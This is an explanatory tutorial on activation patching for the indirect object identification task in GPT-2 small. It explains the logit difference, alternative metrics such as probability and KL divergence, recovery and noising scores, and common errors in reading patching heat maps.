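# Activation patching on indirect object identification: the logit difference, the corrupted prompt and the direction of the patch

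## The sentence task, the model and the three runs of a patch

Activation patching is a method for locating the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves its intermediate values (activations), and copies some of them into a run on a second, slightly different input. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that the behaviour depends on. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal components of trained AI models produce their behaviour.

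Many students learn activation patching on one kind of sentence. The next word after "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should be "Mary", and GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models, predicts it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", and worked out which components of the model perform it. The task suits teaching because the model is small enough to run on a free online GPU and students can check their results against the paper's.

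The exercise comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who wrote TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* as a fast and deliberately less rigorous replication of the IOI paper. TransformerLens is a software library for reading and overwriting the activations of GPT-style models. Nanda took the patching technique from Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, who called it "causal tracing" in a 2022 paper on how GPT models store facts. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp, built its own IOI exercises from Nanda's notebook and the IOI paper. They are section 1.4.1 of its free online curriculum, according to the numbering in Kaieda's (2026) *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*. An unofficial study companion, arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, lists the section's parts as a task setup, logit attribution,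 activation patching, path patching and a full replication of the paper.

### GPT-2 small, from tokens to logits

GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common first name is usually a single token, and the token includes the space in front of it, so " John" and "John" are different entries. The shops sentence comes to 14 tokens. TransformerLens puts a start-of-text marker in front, which makes 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14. (OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with a marker there, but Nanda finds that the model often behaves more stably with one.)

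At every position, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. Each of the twelve layers that follow has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each part takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers.

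Each layer has 12 attention heads, making 144 in the whole model. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can read from. These weights add up to one and form the head's attention pattern. The head then uses them to average the "value" vectors from those positions, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately, so information about one word can affect the prediction at another only if an attention head moves it there, which is why explanations of IOI are mostly about heads.

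After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. To get a probability, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

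P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit(Mary) − logit(John))

In Nanda's opening example, John and Mary go to a store, and the prompt ends at "John gave a bottle of milk to". For the next token, GPT-2 small gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and " John" 15.35. The logit difference, 2.74, is the score that the exercise uses throughout. It means that " Mary" is e^2.74, or about 15.5, times as likely as " John", which agrees up to rounding with their probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%.

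### The task and its four positions

An IOI sentence has an opening clause that introduces two people and a main clause in which one of them gives or says something to the other. Four positions matter. In the shops sentence, S1 is the first mention of the subject, " John" at position 2. IO is the indirect object, " Mary" at position 4. S2 is the second mention of the subject, " John" at position 10, and END is the last token, " to" at position 14, where the model makes its prediction. The correct answer is the name that appears only once.

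Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling them with words from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every inserted word was a single token so that positions would line up. They used both name orders ("John and Mary" and "Mary and John") because with only the first, a model could succeed by always choosing the second name.

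Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between IO and the subject across 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. IO scored above the subject in 99.3% of the sentences, but its mean probability was only 49%. These figures are compatible because the logit difference and the 99.3% compare only the two names, while the 49% also depends on every other token. In the milk example, " the" and " them" each take over 4% of the probability, but neither affects the comparison between Mary and John. Accuracy on IOI therefore depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small, which can't be read as a fall from 99.3% without checking how each figure was scored.

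The model seems to use repetition to pick the name. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object as well, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift to Mary. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

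### The circuit of 26 heads

In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a behaviour. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven classes, which is 18% of the model's heads. The paper's figure of 1.1% is a share of pairs of a head and a token position, and it is lower because each head in the circuit matters at only one or a few positions. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, with both counted from zero; Nanda writes it as L9H9. "S1+1" in the table is the token just after S1.

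| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copy information about the subject's name onto the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Mark the name as a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Mark the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
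| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

In the shops sentence, the circuit starts by detecting the repeated name at the second " John". Duplicate-token heads there attend directly to the first " John". Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous-token head has already written, at " and", that the token before it was " John". An induction head at the second " John" attends to a token that followed an earlier " John", which here is " and". Before this paper, researchers knew induction heads as heads that continue repeated text, and Wang and colleagues had not expected to find them detecting a repeated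 name.

By this stage the residual stream at S2 encodes that "John" is a repeat, but the model makes its prediction at END. The S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to END, placing an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. Their output at END enters the queries of the name movers. It contains the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention, and the position has the larger effect. The name movers would otherwise spread their attention over the names in the sentence, but with this input they put an average of 0.59 of it on IO and copy that name. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues computed what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

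Two classes complicate this picture. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, which would limit the training penalty when the model is wrong, but nobody had tested this when the paper appeared. The researchers found the backup name movers unexpectedly while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the late layers changed their behavior and compensated. A small change after removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head had no role in the intact model.

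The list of 26 heads is a good answer key for the exercise, but the paper reports gaps in it. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads still produce 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is strong support. But the researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and they found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the full model's original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. The model can still do the task without any single MLP after the first, but it fails when all of those later MLPs are removed together.

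### One patch in three runs

The first two prompts in Nanda's notebook are a natural pair for a patch. They are the same, token for token, except at S2.

The clean run uses the original sentence, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The student feeds it to the model and caches the activations, which means storing every value the model computes at each layer and position. At END, logit(Mary) minus logit(John) is 3.337.

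For the corrupted run, the student changes only S2: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". Now "Mary" repeats and the right answer is "John". The student subtracts John's logit from Mary's, as in the clean run, and gets −3.202. The result is negative because the model now correctly favors "John".

The patched run also starts from the corrupted sentence. The model computes as usual until it reaches an activation the student has picked, such as the output of head 9.9 at END. A short function, called a hook, then overwrites that activation with the value cached from the clean run. Every later layer computes from this one clean value and the corrupted values everywhere else. The student calculates the logit difference again and compares it with 3.337 and −3.202.

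The architecture alone determines the outcome of some patches. Before the first layer, the residual streams of the two prompts differ only at S2, so copying in the clean vector there turns the corrupted run into the clean run, and the score must be 3.337. Patching the residual stream at IO, in any layer, has no effect. Attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, and the prompts match up to position 9, so the clean and corrupted values at position 4 are identical and the score stays at −3.202. If a student's code gives any other result in these two cases, beyond rounding error, it has a bug.

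In the clean run, head 9.9 at END attends mostly to "Mary" and raises the logit for that name. In the corrupted run, the S-inhibition heads steer it away from "Mary", and it favours "John". Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run should therefore raise the score. The size of the increase has to be measured, because the heads in layers 10 and 11 read the changed residual stream and may add to the patch's effect or counteract it.

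Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that an activation cached at position 10 of one sentence is copied to the corresponding word of the other. Each pair of prompts needs one clean run, one corrupted run, and one patched run for every activation the student wants to test. Testing the residual stream at the start of each layer and at each position takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs, and testing each head's output, with all its positions replaced together, takes 144. The student can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the patch breaks a correct answer.

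## The logit difference and the alternatives to it

The logit difference is the logit of the clean prompt's correct name minus the logit of its other name, both measured at the END position. The student uses the same two tokens, subtracted in the same order, in every run. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses this convention for pairs of paraphrased prompts, where a working circuit should give a positive value on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt.

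A single logit is hard to interpret because it has no natural zero. If the model added 5 to every logit in the vocabulary, all its probabilities would stay the same. Training doesn't settle the level either. It rewards the model for the log probability of the right token, which is the token's logit minus a normalising term:

log P(Mary) = logit(Mary) − log Z

Here Z is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. The formula for John contains the same log Z, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

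log P(Mary) − log P(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

In the milk example, the logits of " Mary" and " John" differ by 2.74, and so do their log probabilities. " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, whose natural logarithm is −0.356, so log Z must be about 18.45. " John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54% (logarithm −3.092), which gives a log Z of 18.44, the same up to rounding.

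### Eight prompts in four pairs

Nanda's TransformerLens notebook scores the model on eight prompts. They come from four templates, each used twice, once with each of its two names as the answer. Every name is a single token, because a name of two tokens would have no single logit to read. *Beyond Patching* handles longer answers by scoring only their first token. All eight prompts have 15 positions, so END is at the same position in each. When sentences differ in length, Nanda suggests adding filler words or padding the shorter ones on the left.

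| Names and setting | Score when the first-mentioned name is the answer | Score when the second-mentioned name is the answer | Mean of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, shops, bag | 3.202 (John) | 3.337 (Mary) | 3.27 |
| Tom and James, park, ball | 2.709 (Tom) | 3.797 (James) | 3.25 |
| Dan and Sid, shops, apple | 1.720 (Dan) | 5.281 (Sid) | 3.50 |
| Martin and Amy, park, drink | 2.601 (Martin) | 5.767 (Amy) | 4.18 |

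The mean of the eight scores is 3.552, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on 100,000 sentences. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports 3.73 for a set built from 16 names. The eight scores vary widely. The model gives the right name less than 6 times the probability of the wrong one when the answer is "Dan", and about 320 times when it is "Amy".

Much of that spread is unrelated to finding the indirect object. Nanda found that a constant in the model's last normalisation step raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. This lowers the score by 1 when "Mary" is the answer and raises it by 1 when "John" is, so it cancels in the pair's mean, as does any other fixed preference. In all four pairs in the table, the score is higher when the answer is the name mentioned second (4.55 on average, against 2.56), which suggests a preference for that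 position. But each template keeps its names in one order, so these eight prompts can't distinguish a preference for second position from a preference for particular names, such as "Amy".

A fixed preference also cancels when the student subtracts one run's score from another's on the same prompt, because it affects both scores equally. Pairing therefore matters most when the student interprets the score itself rather than a difference between runs, or divides the score into contributions from different parts of the model.

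Eight prompts are better suited to teaching the method than to establishing a result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the connections between components of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. With that much variation, and if the prompts were independent, the standard error of an average would be about 18% of the mean with eight prompts and about 2% with 500. It is also worth keeping the score for each prompt, because a good average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

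### Why the score is nearly linear

A token's logit is the dot product of the rescaled final residual stream at END with that token's column of the unembedding matrix, plus a constant. Subtracting one logit from another leaves a single dot product:

logit difference = r · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ + (b_Mary − b_John)

Here r is the residual stream after centring, σ is the scale the model divides it by, u is a token's column and b is its constant. Researchers call the vector u_Mary − u_John the logit difference direction. A direction can be defined in the same way for any pair of answers. *For What Reason?* (2026) uses one for "able" against "unable" to study how models represent causes and contrasts.

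Since r is the sum of the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, the score also splits into one term for each of them. Nanda uses this to estimate each head's direct effect on the score. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the logit difference by nearly 2, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name relative to the correct one by about 7.

Only σ breaks the linearity, because it depends on the whole residual stream. Changing one head's output therefore slightly rescales every other component's contribution. Nanda treats σ as fixed because a single component usually has little influence on it. Computing the average score from the direction gives 3.552, exactly the measured value, but this checks only the algebra and not the assumption that σ is fixed, because the calculation uses the σ from those same runs. The calculation also leaves out the constants b, which is safe for the paired average.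 For the shops prompt alone, leaving them out would give about 4.3 instead of 3.3.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the logit difference is a natural unit for transformers. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In an IOI sentence, this component raises the logit difference by 1 however confident the model already was, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the rest of the model.

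Whether effects add up in this way has to be tested, because later layers read from the stream as well as add to it. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured how much replacing a name mover's output changed the logit difference, then repeated the measurement with an upstream S-inhibition head altered. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts met their size criteria in all eight templates. They still call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads is unresolved.

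The finding supports adding up fixed outputs at the end of the model, but not adding up the patching scores of heads that feed one another. In each of these runs, the name mover's output was set by hand, so it couldn't react to the change upstream. In an ordinary patch it would react, because S-inhibition heads steer the name movers.

### What the subtraction removes and what it hides

To continue an IOI sentence, the model has to predict whether the next word is a name, rather than a word like "the" or "her", and which name it is. The logit difference isolates the choice of name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model predict a name but doesn't help it identify the indirect object, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the head's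 effect.

The table below shows some changes to the milk example, starting from Nanda's published logits and probabilities. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved from the original.

| Change to the logits | Logit difference | P(Mary) | log P(Mary) | Rank of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 70% | −0.36 | 1 | 0 |
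| "Mary" up by 2 | 4.74 | 95% | −0.06 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "John" down by 2 | 4.74 | 73% | −0.32 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Both up by 2 | 2.74 | 90% | −0.11 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Both down by 3 | 2.74 | 12% | −2.12 | 3 | 1.00 |

Raising the logits of both names by 2 increases the probability of "Mary" by 20 percentage points, though the model is no better at telling the two people apart. The logit difference stays at 2.74, which is what someone studying IOI wants.

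The same cancellation can hide a failure. Lowering both names' logits by 3 also leaves the logit difference at 2.74, but " the" and " them" then have higher logits than " Mary", and the model would write "John gave a bottle of milk to the". Even in the unaltered run, " the" has a slightly higher logit than " John", so the two names in the subtraction aren't the model's top two candidates.

Accuracy does reflect such failures if the name has to be the model's top choice. By that measure, GPT-2 small gets 92% and Llama-3.1 8B, a far larger model, gets 71% on the IOI sentences in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The larger model probably scores lower because it often ranks a continuation that isn't a name highest, rather than because it is worse at identifying who received the apple.

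A rise in the score is ambiguous too, since the table gives 4.74 both when "Mary" goes up by 2 and when "John" goes down by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as a source of false positives, particularly when patching into a corrupted run. The model usually gives the wrong name a high probability in that run, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. They recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two names separately.

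A drop in the wrong answer's logit isn't always an artefact, however. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options and scores the correct option's logit relative to the mean logit of all four, to catch components that help by lowering the logits of wrong options. Looking at the correct and wrong answers' logits separately shows which of them produced a gain, but it takes further experiments to tell whether the wrong answer's logit fell through suppression or through damage.

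### Probability, log probability, rank and KL divergence

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the main alternatives to the logit difference in a patching experiment with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As the patch moves through the layers, the rank of the correct answer changes only around layer 15, where its logit overtakes the last competitors. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a large rise in probability. Soon afterwards, both the probability and the log probability level off because the answer is already the model's top prediction. Plotting only rank would therefore single out layer 15, while plotting only probability would single out layer 17 in the same runs.

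Probability depends exponentially on the logits and can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heat maps of probability therefore tend to look too sharp, because they magnify effects near the middle of the range and shrink the rest towards zero.

Zhang and Nanda saw a similar effect when they studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers at each token of the prompt, using a corrupted prompt about a different subject. The effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. An earlier study had proposed that the model retrieves the fact at the last subject token, and the evidence for this looks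 much stronger when the effects are measured by probability.

Log probability works better when a token is very unlikely, because lowering the token's logit by 2 then lowers its log probability by almost exactly 2. When a token is already likely, its log probability has little room to rise. In the table above, raising the "Mary" logit by 2 adds only 0.30 to log P(Mary). Log probability also rises when a component raises the logits of names in general, because it compares "Mary" with the whole vocabulary, not just "John".

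Accuracy and rank depend on crossing a threshold. If several heads each add a little to the right answer, a student using accuracy may conclude that none of them matters, or that only the head that happened to push the answer over the threshold does. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports experiments on how small models plan rhymes. One patch lowered the logit of the word the model would otherwise have produced by 9.72. This is a large effect, but about 25 logits separated that word from the target rhyme, so the rhyme never became the top prediction and the recorded success rate was 0%. The paper concludes that testing for the top token was the wrong metric. Such tests are more useful at the end of a project, for checking whether a finished circuit gets the answer right.

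KL divergence compares complete distributions and needs no pair of answers. For a clean distribution P_clean and another distribution P it is

KL = Σ P_clean(t) × log( P_clean(t) / P(t) )

summed over every token t. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces the divergence from the clean run. This suits models or tasks without a reliable right answer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adopts it for a model with an unusual residual stream, because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that the model knew the fact.

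KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, which is a weakness for IOI. In the table, raising both names gives a divergence of 0.26 and raising only "Mary" gives 0.30, so the measure barely distinguishes making both names more likely from choosing better between them. It can also fail numerically, since a probability that the computer rounds to zero makes the sum infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report numerical problems with it in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which keeps the result between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.693. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses it alongside a separate measure of how much of the answer's margin a patch recovers. The second measure is a sensible precaution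 because a bounded score can saturate.

Some tasks have many right answers. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", and any number above 45 is correct. Méloux and colleagues use a difference of probabilities for this task and keep the logit difference for IOI. The probabilities of all the valid years add up to the chance that the model gives an acceptable answer, whereas the sum of their logits has no such interpretation.

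### How probability hid a negative name mover

Zhang and Nanda's experiment on GPT-2 small provides the clearest evidence against probability as a metric for IOI. They made S2-swapped prompts from 500 IOI sentences by changing the second mention of the subject to the other name. They then patched each head's clean output into the corrupted runs, one head at a time and at all positions together. To avoid judging heat maps by eye, they counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. This rule identifies outliers among the heads and doesn't test for statistical significance.

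In the corrupted run, where "John" is the right answer, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "John". Patching in their clean outputs lowers the logit of "Mary" instead, so the logit difference should fall. Both heads passed the threshold when Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference, but 11.10 no longer passed when they measured the probability of "Mary", the original indirect object (IO).

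The mean effect on probability across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the lower detection threshold at −0.027. But the corrupted run gives IO an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. To be detected, a head would have to remove at least nine-tenths of that probability. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected even though it removed nearly three-quarters.

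How far a negative head can lower P(IO) depends on the corrupted prompt. The table shows how P(IO) would change if IO's logit changed by 2. The starting values are averages that Zhang and Nanda measured, each treated as the probability for a single prompt.

| Run | P(IO) | After lowering IO's logit by 2 | After raising it by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 48% | 11% | 87% |
| Random noise added to S2 | 13% | 2% | 52% |
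| S2-swapped prompt | 3% | 0.4% | 19% |
| ABC prompt | 0.05% | 0.007% | 0.4% |

On the S2-swapped prompt, a head that lowers the logit by 2 reduces the probability by less than 3 percentage points, while a head that raises the logit by 2 increases it by 16. With noise, the starting probability is higher, and Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers by probability. With ABC prompts, in which three unrelated names replace the originals ("Alice and Bob went to the shops, Charlie gave the bag to"), P(IO) is only 0.0005, and they detected neither by probability. The logit difference still reveals both, because the model assigns logits to "Mary" and "John" even when neither name is in the prompt, and a logit has no lower bound.

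Log probability has no floor either, so it should avoid this problem, though Zhang and Nanda didn't include it. On arithmetic problems, they tried a metric that includes the change in probability divided by the starting probability, and dividing by such tiny values exaggerated the contrast between layers. KL divergence matched the logit difference on the S2-swapped prompts, but it missed both negative name movers when they replaced only S1 and IO with random names.

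Negative heads lower the logit difference, so a proposed circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. Mueller and colleagues deal with it by reporting two scores based on the logit difference. One measures how well the circuit performs the task, and the other measures how far its behaviour departs from the full model's in either direction.

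Mueller and colleagues concede that "No choice of m is perfect", where m is the metric, and chose the logit difference based on Zhang and Nanda's experiments. A student can use several metrics, because every patched run already produces the full set of logits, and calculating metrics from them takes little compute compared with running the model. Heimersheim and Nanda advise doing so, and they trust the logit difference most where the results disagree.

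## Turning the logit difference into a recovery score

A patched run with a logit difference of 2 could be a nearly complete repair or no change at all, depending on where the two unpatched runs stand. The recovery score places each patched run on a scale between them:

recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three terms are logit differences. A score of 0 means the patched run has the same logit difference as the corrupted run, and a score of 1 means it has the same logit difference as the clean run. Over the eight prompts in TransformerLens' notebook, the logit difference averages 3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the corrupted run, so the denominator is 7.10.

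| Patched logit difference | Calculation | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.55 | 0 / 7.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.55 / 7.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5.55 / 7.10 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 7.55 / 7.10 | 1.06 |

The score is linear in the logit difference, so each extra unit adds 0.14 to the score, but the odds between the names don't change in proportion. On a prompt with these baselines, "Mary" is about 7 times as likely as "John" at a score of 0.78 and about 35 times as likely in the clean run.

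The two baselines are exact opposites because the notebook builds its corrupted set by swapping the two prompts in each pair. The corrupted set therefore contains the same eight sentences in a different order, while the answer tokens keep their original order. If a student reorders the answer tokens too, the corrupted average will be +3.55, the same as the clean average, and the denominator will be zero. To catch this and most other mistakes in the formula, a student can check that the scoring function returns 0 for the logits of the unpatched corrupted run and 1 for those of the clean run.

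### Scores below 0 and above 1

The score can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patched run mixes activations from two prompts and its logit difference can land outside the range between the two baselines. For example, suppose that on the clean prompt the negative name movers lower the logit difference by 2 and the rest of the model contributes 5.55, for a total of 3.55. On the S2-swapped prompt both contributions change sign, to +2 and −5.55.

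If the student copies in only the clean outputs of the negative name movers, the total is −5.55 − 2 = −7.55, and the score is −0.56. Copying in everything except those heads gives 5.55 + 2 = 7.55, and a score of 1.56. This arithmetic holds the unpatched heads fixed. In a real run, the outputs of heads in later layers would also change. A negative score can therefore identify a head that lowers the logit difference in the intact model, and a score above 1 can mean that the patch left such heads out. Clipping the scores to between 0 and 1 before plotting would hide both.

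The score also doesn't measure what fraction of the computation the patched component performs. Copying in the clean residual stream at S2 before the first layer gives a score of exactly 1. Copying it in at END after the last layer does too, because the model computes the answer's logits from that vector alone. The two patches restore the same information at different stages, so adding their scores makes no sense. For a patch that covers many components, the number of components also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

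### Scoring a patch that breaks the answer

When the student copies corrupted activations into the clean run (noising), the natural starting point is the clean baseline:

noising score = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

A noising score of 0 means that the patch did not lower the logit difference, and 1 means that it lowered it to the corrupted level. If corrupting one head lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2, its noising score is 1.55 / 7.10 = 0.22. The recovery formula gives 0.78 for the same value of 2. The two results always add up to 1 because one measures the distance from the clean value and the other measures the distance from the corrupted value. A head's scores from the two directions of patching needn't add up to 1, since they come from different runs.

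The patching functions in TransformerLens don't fix a convention. They take the tokens for one run, the cached activations from another and a metric that the user supplies, then return the value of that metric for every patch. The library's argument names assume that clean activations go into a corrupted run, so a student who wants noising has to pass the clean tokens as "corrupted_tokens" and the corrupted cache as "clean_cache". The sign and range depend on how the author of the exercise wrote the metric. At least three versions are reasonable for noising:

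| Metric in a noising run | Patch has no effect | Patch breaks the answer fully | Patch corrupts a negative name mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted) | 0 | 1 | Below 0 |
| (patched − clean) / (clean − corrupted) | 0 | −1 | Above 0 |
| (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) | 1 | 0 | Above 1 |

The notebook's plotting function colours positive values blue, negative values red and zero white. An important name mover is blue with the first metric and red with the second. With the third, almost the whole map is blue, because most heads have little effect and score close to 1. Before comparing a noising map with someone else's, the student should check what value the metric gives the unpatched clean run.

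### Why two heat maps may not share a scale

The denominator depends on the corrupted prompt. With S2-swapped prompts, the corrupted baseline is −3.55, so a patch that adds 1 to the logit difference scores 1 / 7.10 = 0.14. With ABC prompts, the baseline is near 0 because neither "John" nor "Mary" appears in the sentence, and the same gain scores 1 / 3.55 = 0.28. A head can therefore look twice as important with ABC prompts even though patching it changes the logit difference by the same amount.

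Multiplying each score by its denominator gives back the raw changes, but those changes aren't automatically comparable either. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference in the clean run.

| Head's contribution to the corrupted run | Raw change from the patch | Denominator | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2-swapped prompt: 0 | 1 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| S2-swapped prompt: −1 | 2 | 7.10 | 0.28 |
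| ABC prompt: 0 | 1 | 3.55 | 0.28 |

A head whose output switches to favoring "John" on the S2-swapped prompt scores 0.28 with both kinds of corruption, even though the raw changes differ. A head that contributes nothing to the logit difference in either corrupted run scores 0.14 with the S2 swap and 0.28 with the other corruption. The fairer scale depends on what the head does in the corrupted run, which the score alone doesn't show. Printing both baselines next to each heat map is safest.

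Colours also can't be compared directly between maps. The notebook's plotting function centres the colours on zero but sets no limits, so each map's colour range depends on its own largest value. A head that scores 0.3 on a map of single heads can look as dark as a residual stream patch that scores 1 on another map. Setting the same limits for both plots fixes this.

### How a damaged model scores 0.5

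With S2-swapped prompts, a patch can score 0.5 without carrying any information about who received the bag. If the patch only destroys the model's preference between the two names, the logit difference rises from −3.55 to 0, halfway to the clean value. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an extreme example in which setting all the logits to zero "recovers" half of the logit difference.

Less damage produces a lower score. A patch that weakens the corrupted run's preference by a fifth, to −2.84, scores 0.10, which could be mistaken for a real effect on a map of single heads. Damage that only erases a preference can't raise the average score above 0.5, because a higher score requires the model to favour the clean answer.

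Scores for single prompts differ from 0.5 because of the constant that favours "John" by about 1, which would remain even if a patch erased everything the residual stream contributes. For the shops prompt with "Mary" as the answer, the damaged run would then have a logit difference of −1 and a score of (−1 + 3.202) / 6.539 = 0.34. For its partner, with "John" as the answer, the score would be (1 + 3.337) / 6.539 = 0.66, so the pair would average 0.5.

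A corrupted baseline near 0 removes this false positive. The corrupted run then has no preference to destroy, so the same damage leaves the logit difference near 0 and the patch scores about 0. But that baseline makes the problem worse for noising. Damage that wipes out the clean run's preference gets a noising score of 0.5 with S2-swapped prompts, but 1 with a baseline of 0, so the score can't distinguish it from the removal of an essential component. Nanda points out that zeroing the input tokens would also destroy performance but teach the experimenter very little.

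Plotting the two names' logits separately solves this problem. In the made-up example below, the logits have a mean of zero over the vocabulary, as they do by default in TransformerLens, so each logit has a fixed reference point.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | log P(Mary) | log P(John) | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.00 | 14.45 | −0.50 | −4.05 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 14.45 | 18.00 | −4.05 | −0.50 | 0 |
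| Patch raises "Mary" only | 18.00 | 18.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.5 |
| Patch lowers "John" only | 14.45 | 14.45 | −3.16 | −3.16 | 0.5 |
| Patch makes all logits equal | 0 | 0 | −10.82 | −10.82 | 0.5 |

The last three runs have the same recovery score but differ clearly in the other columns. When the patch makes all the logits equal, "Mary" becomes far less likely than in the corrupted run, which no real repair would do. A patch that restores a working name mover should both raise "Mary" and lower "John", because the head stops copying one name and starts copying the other.

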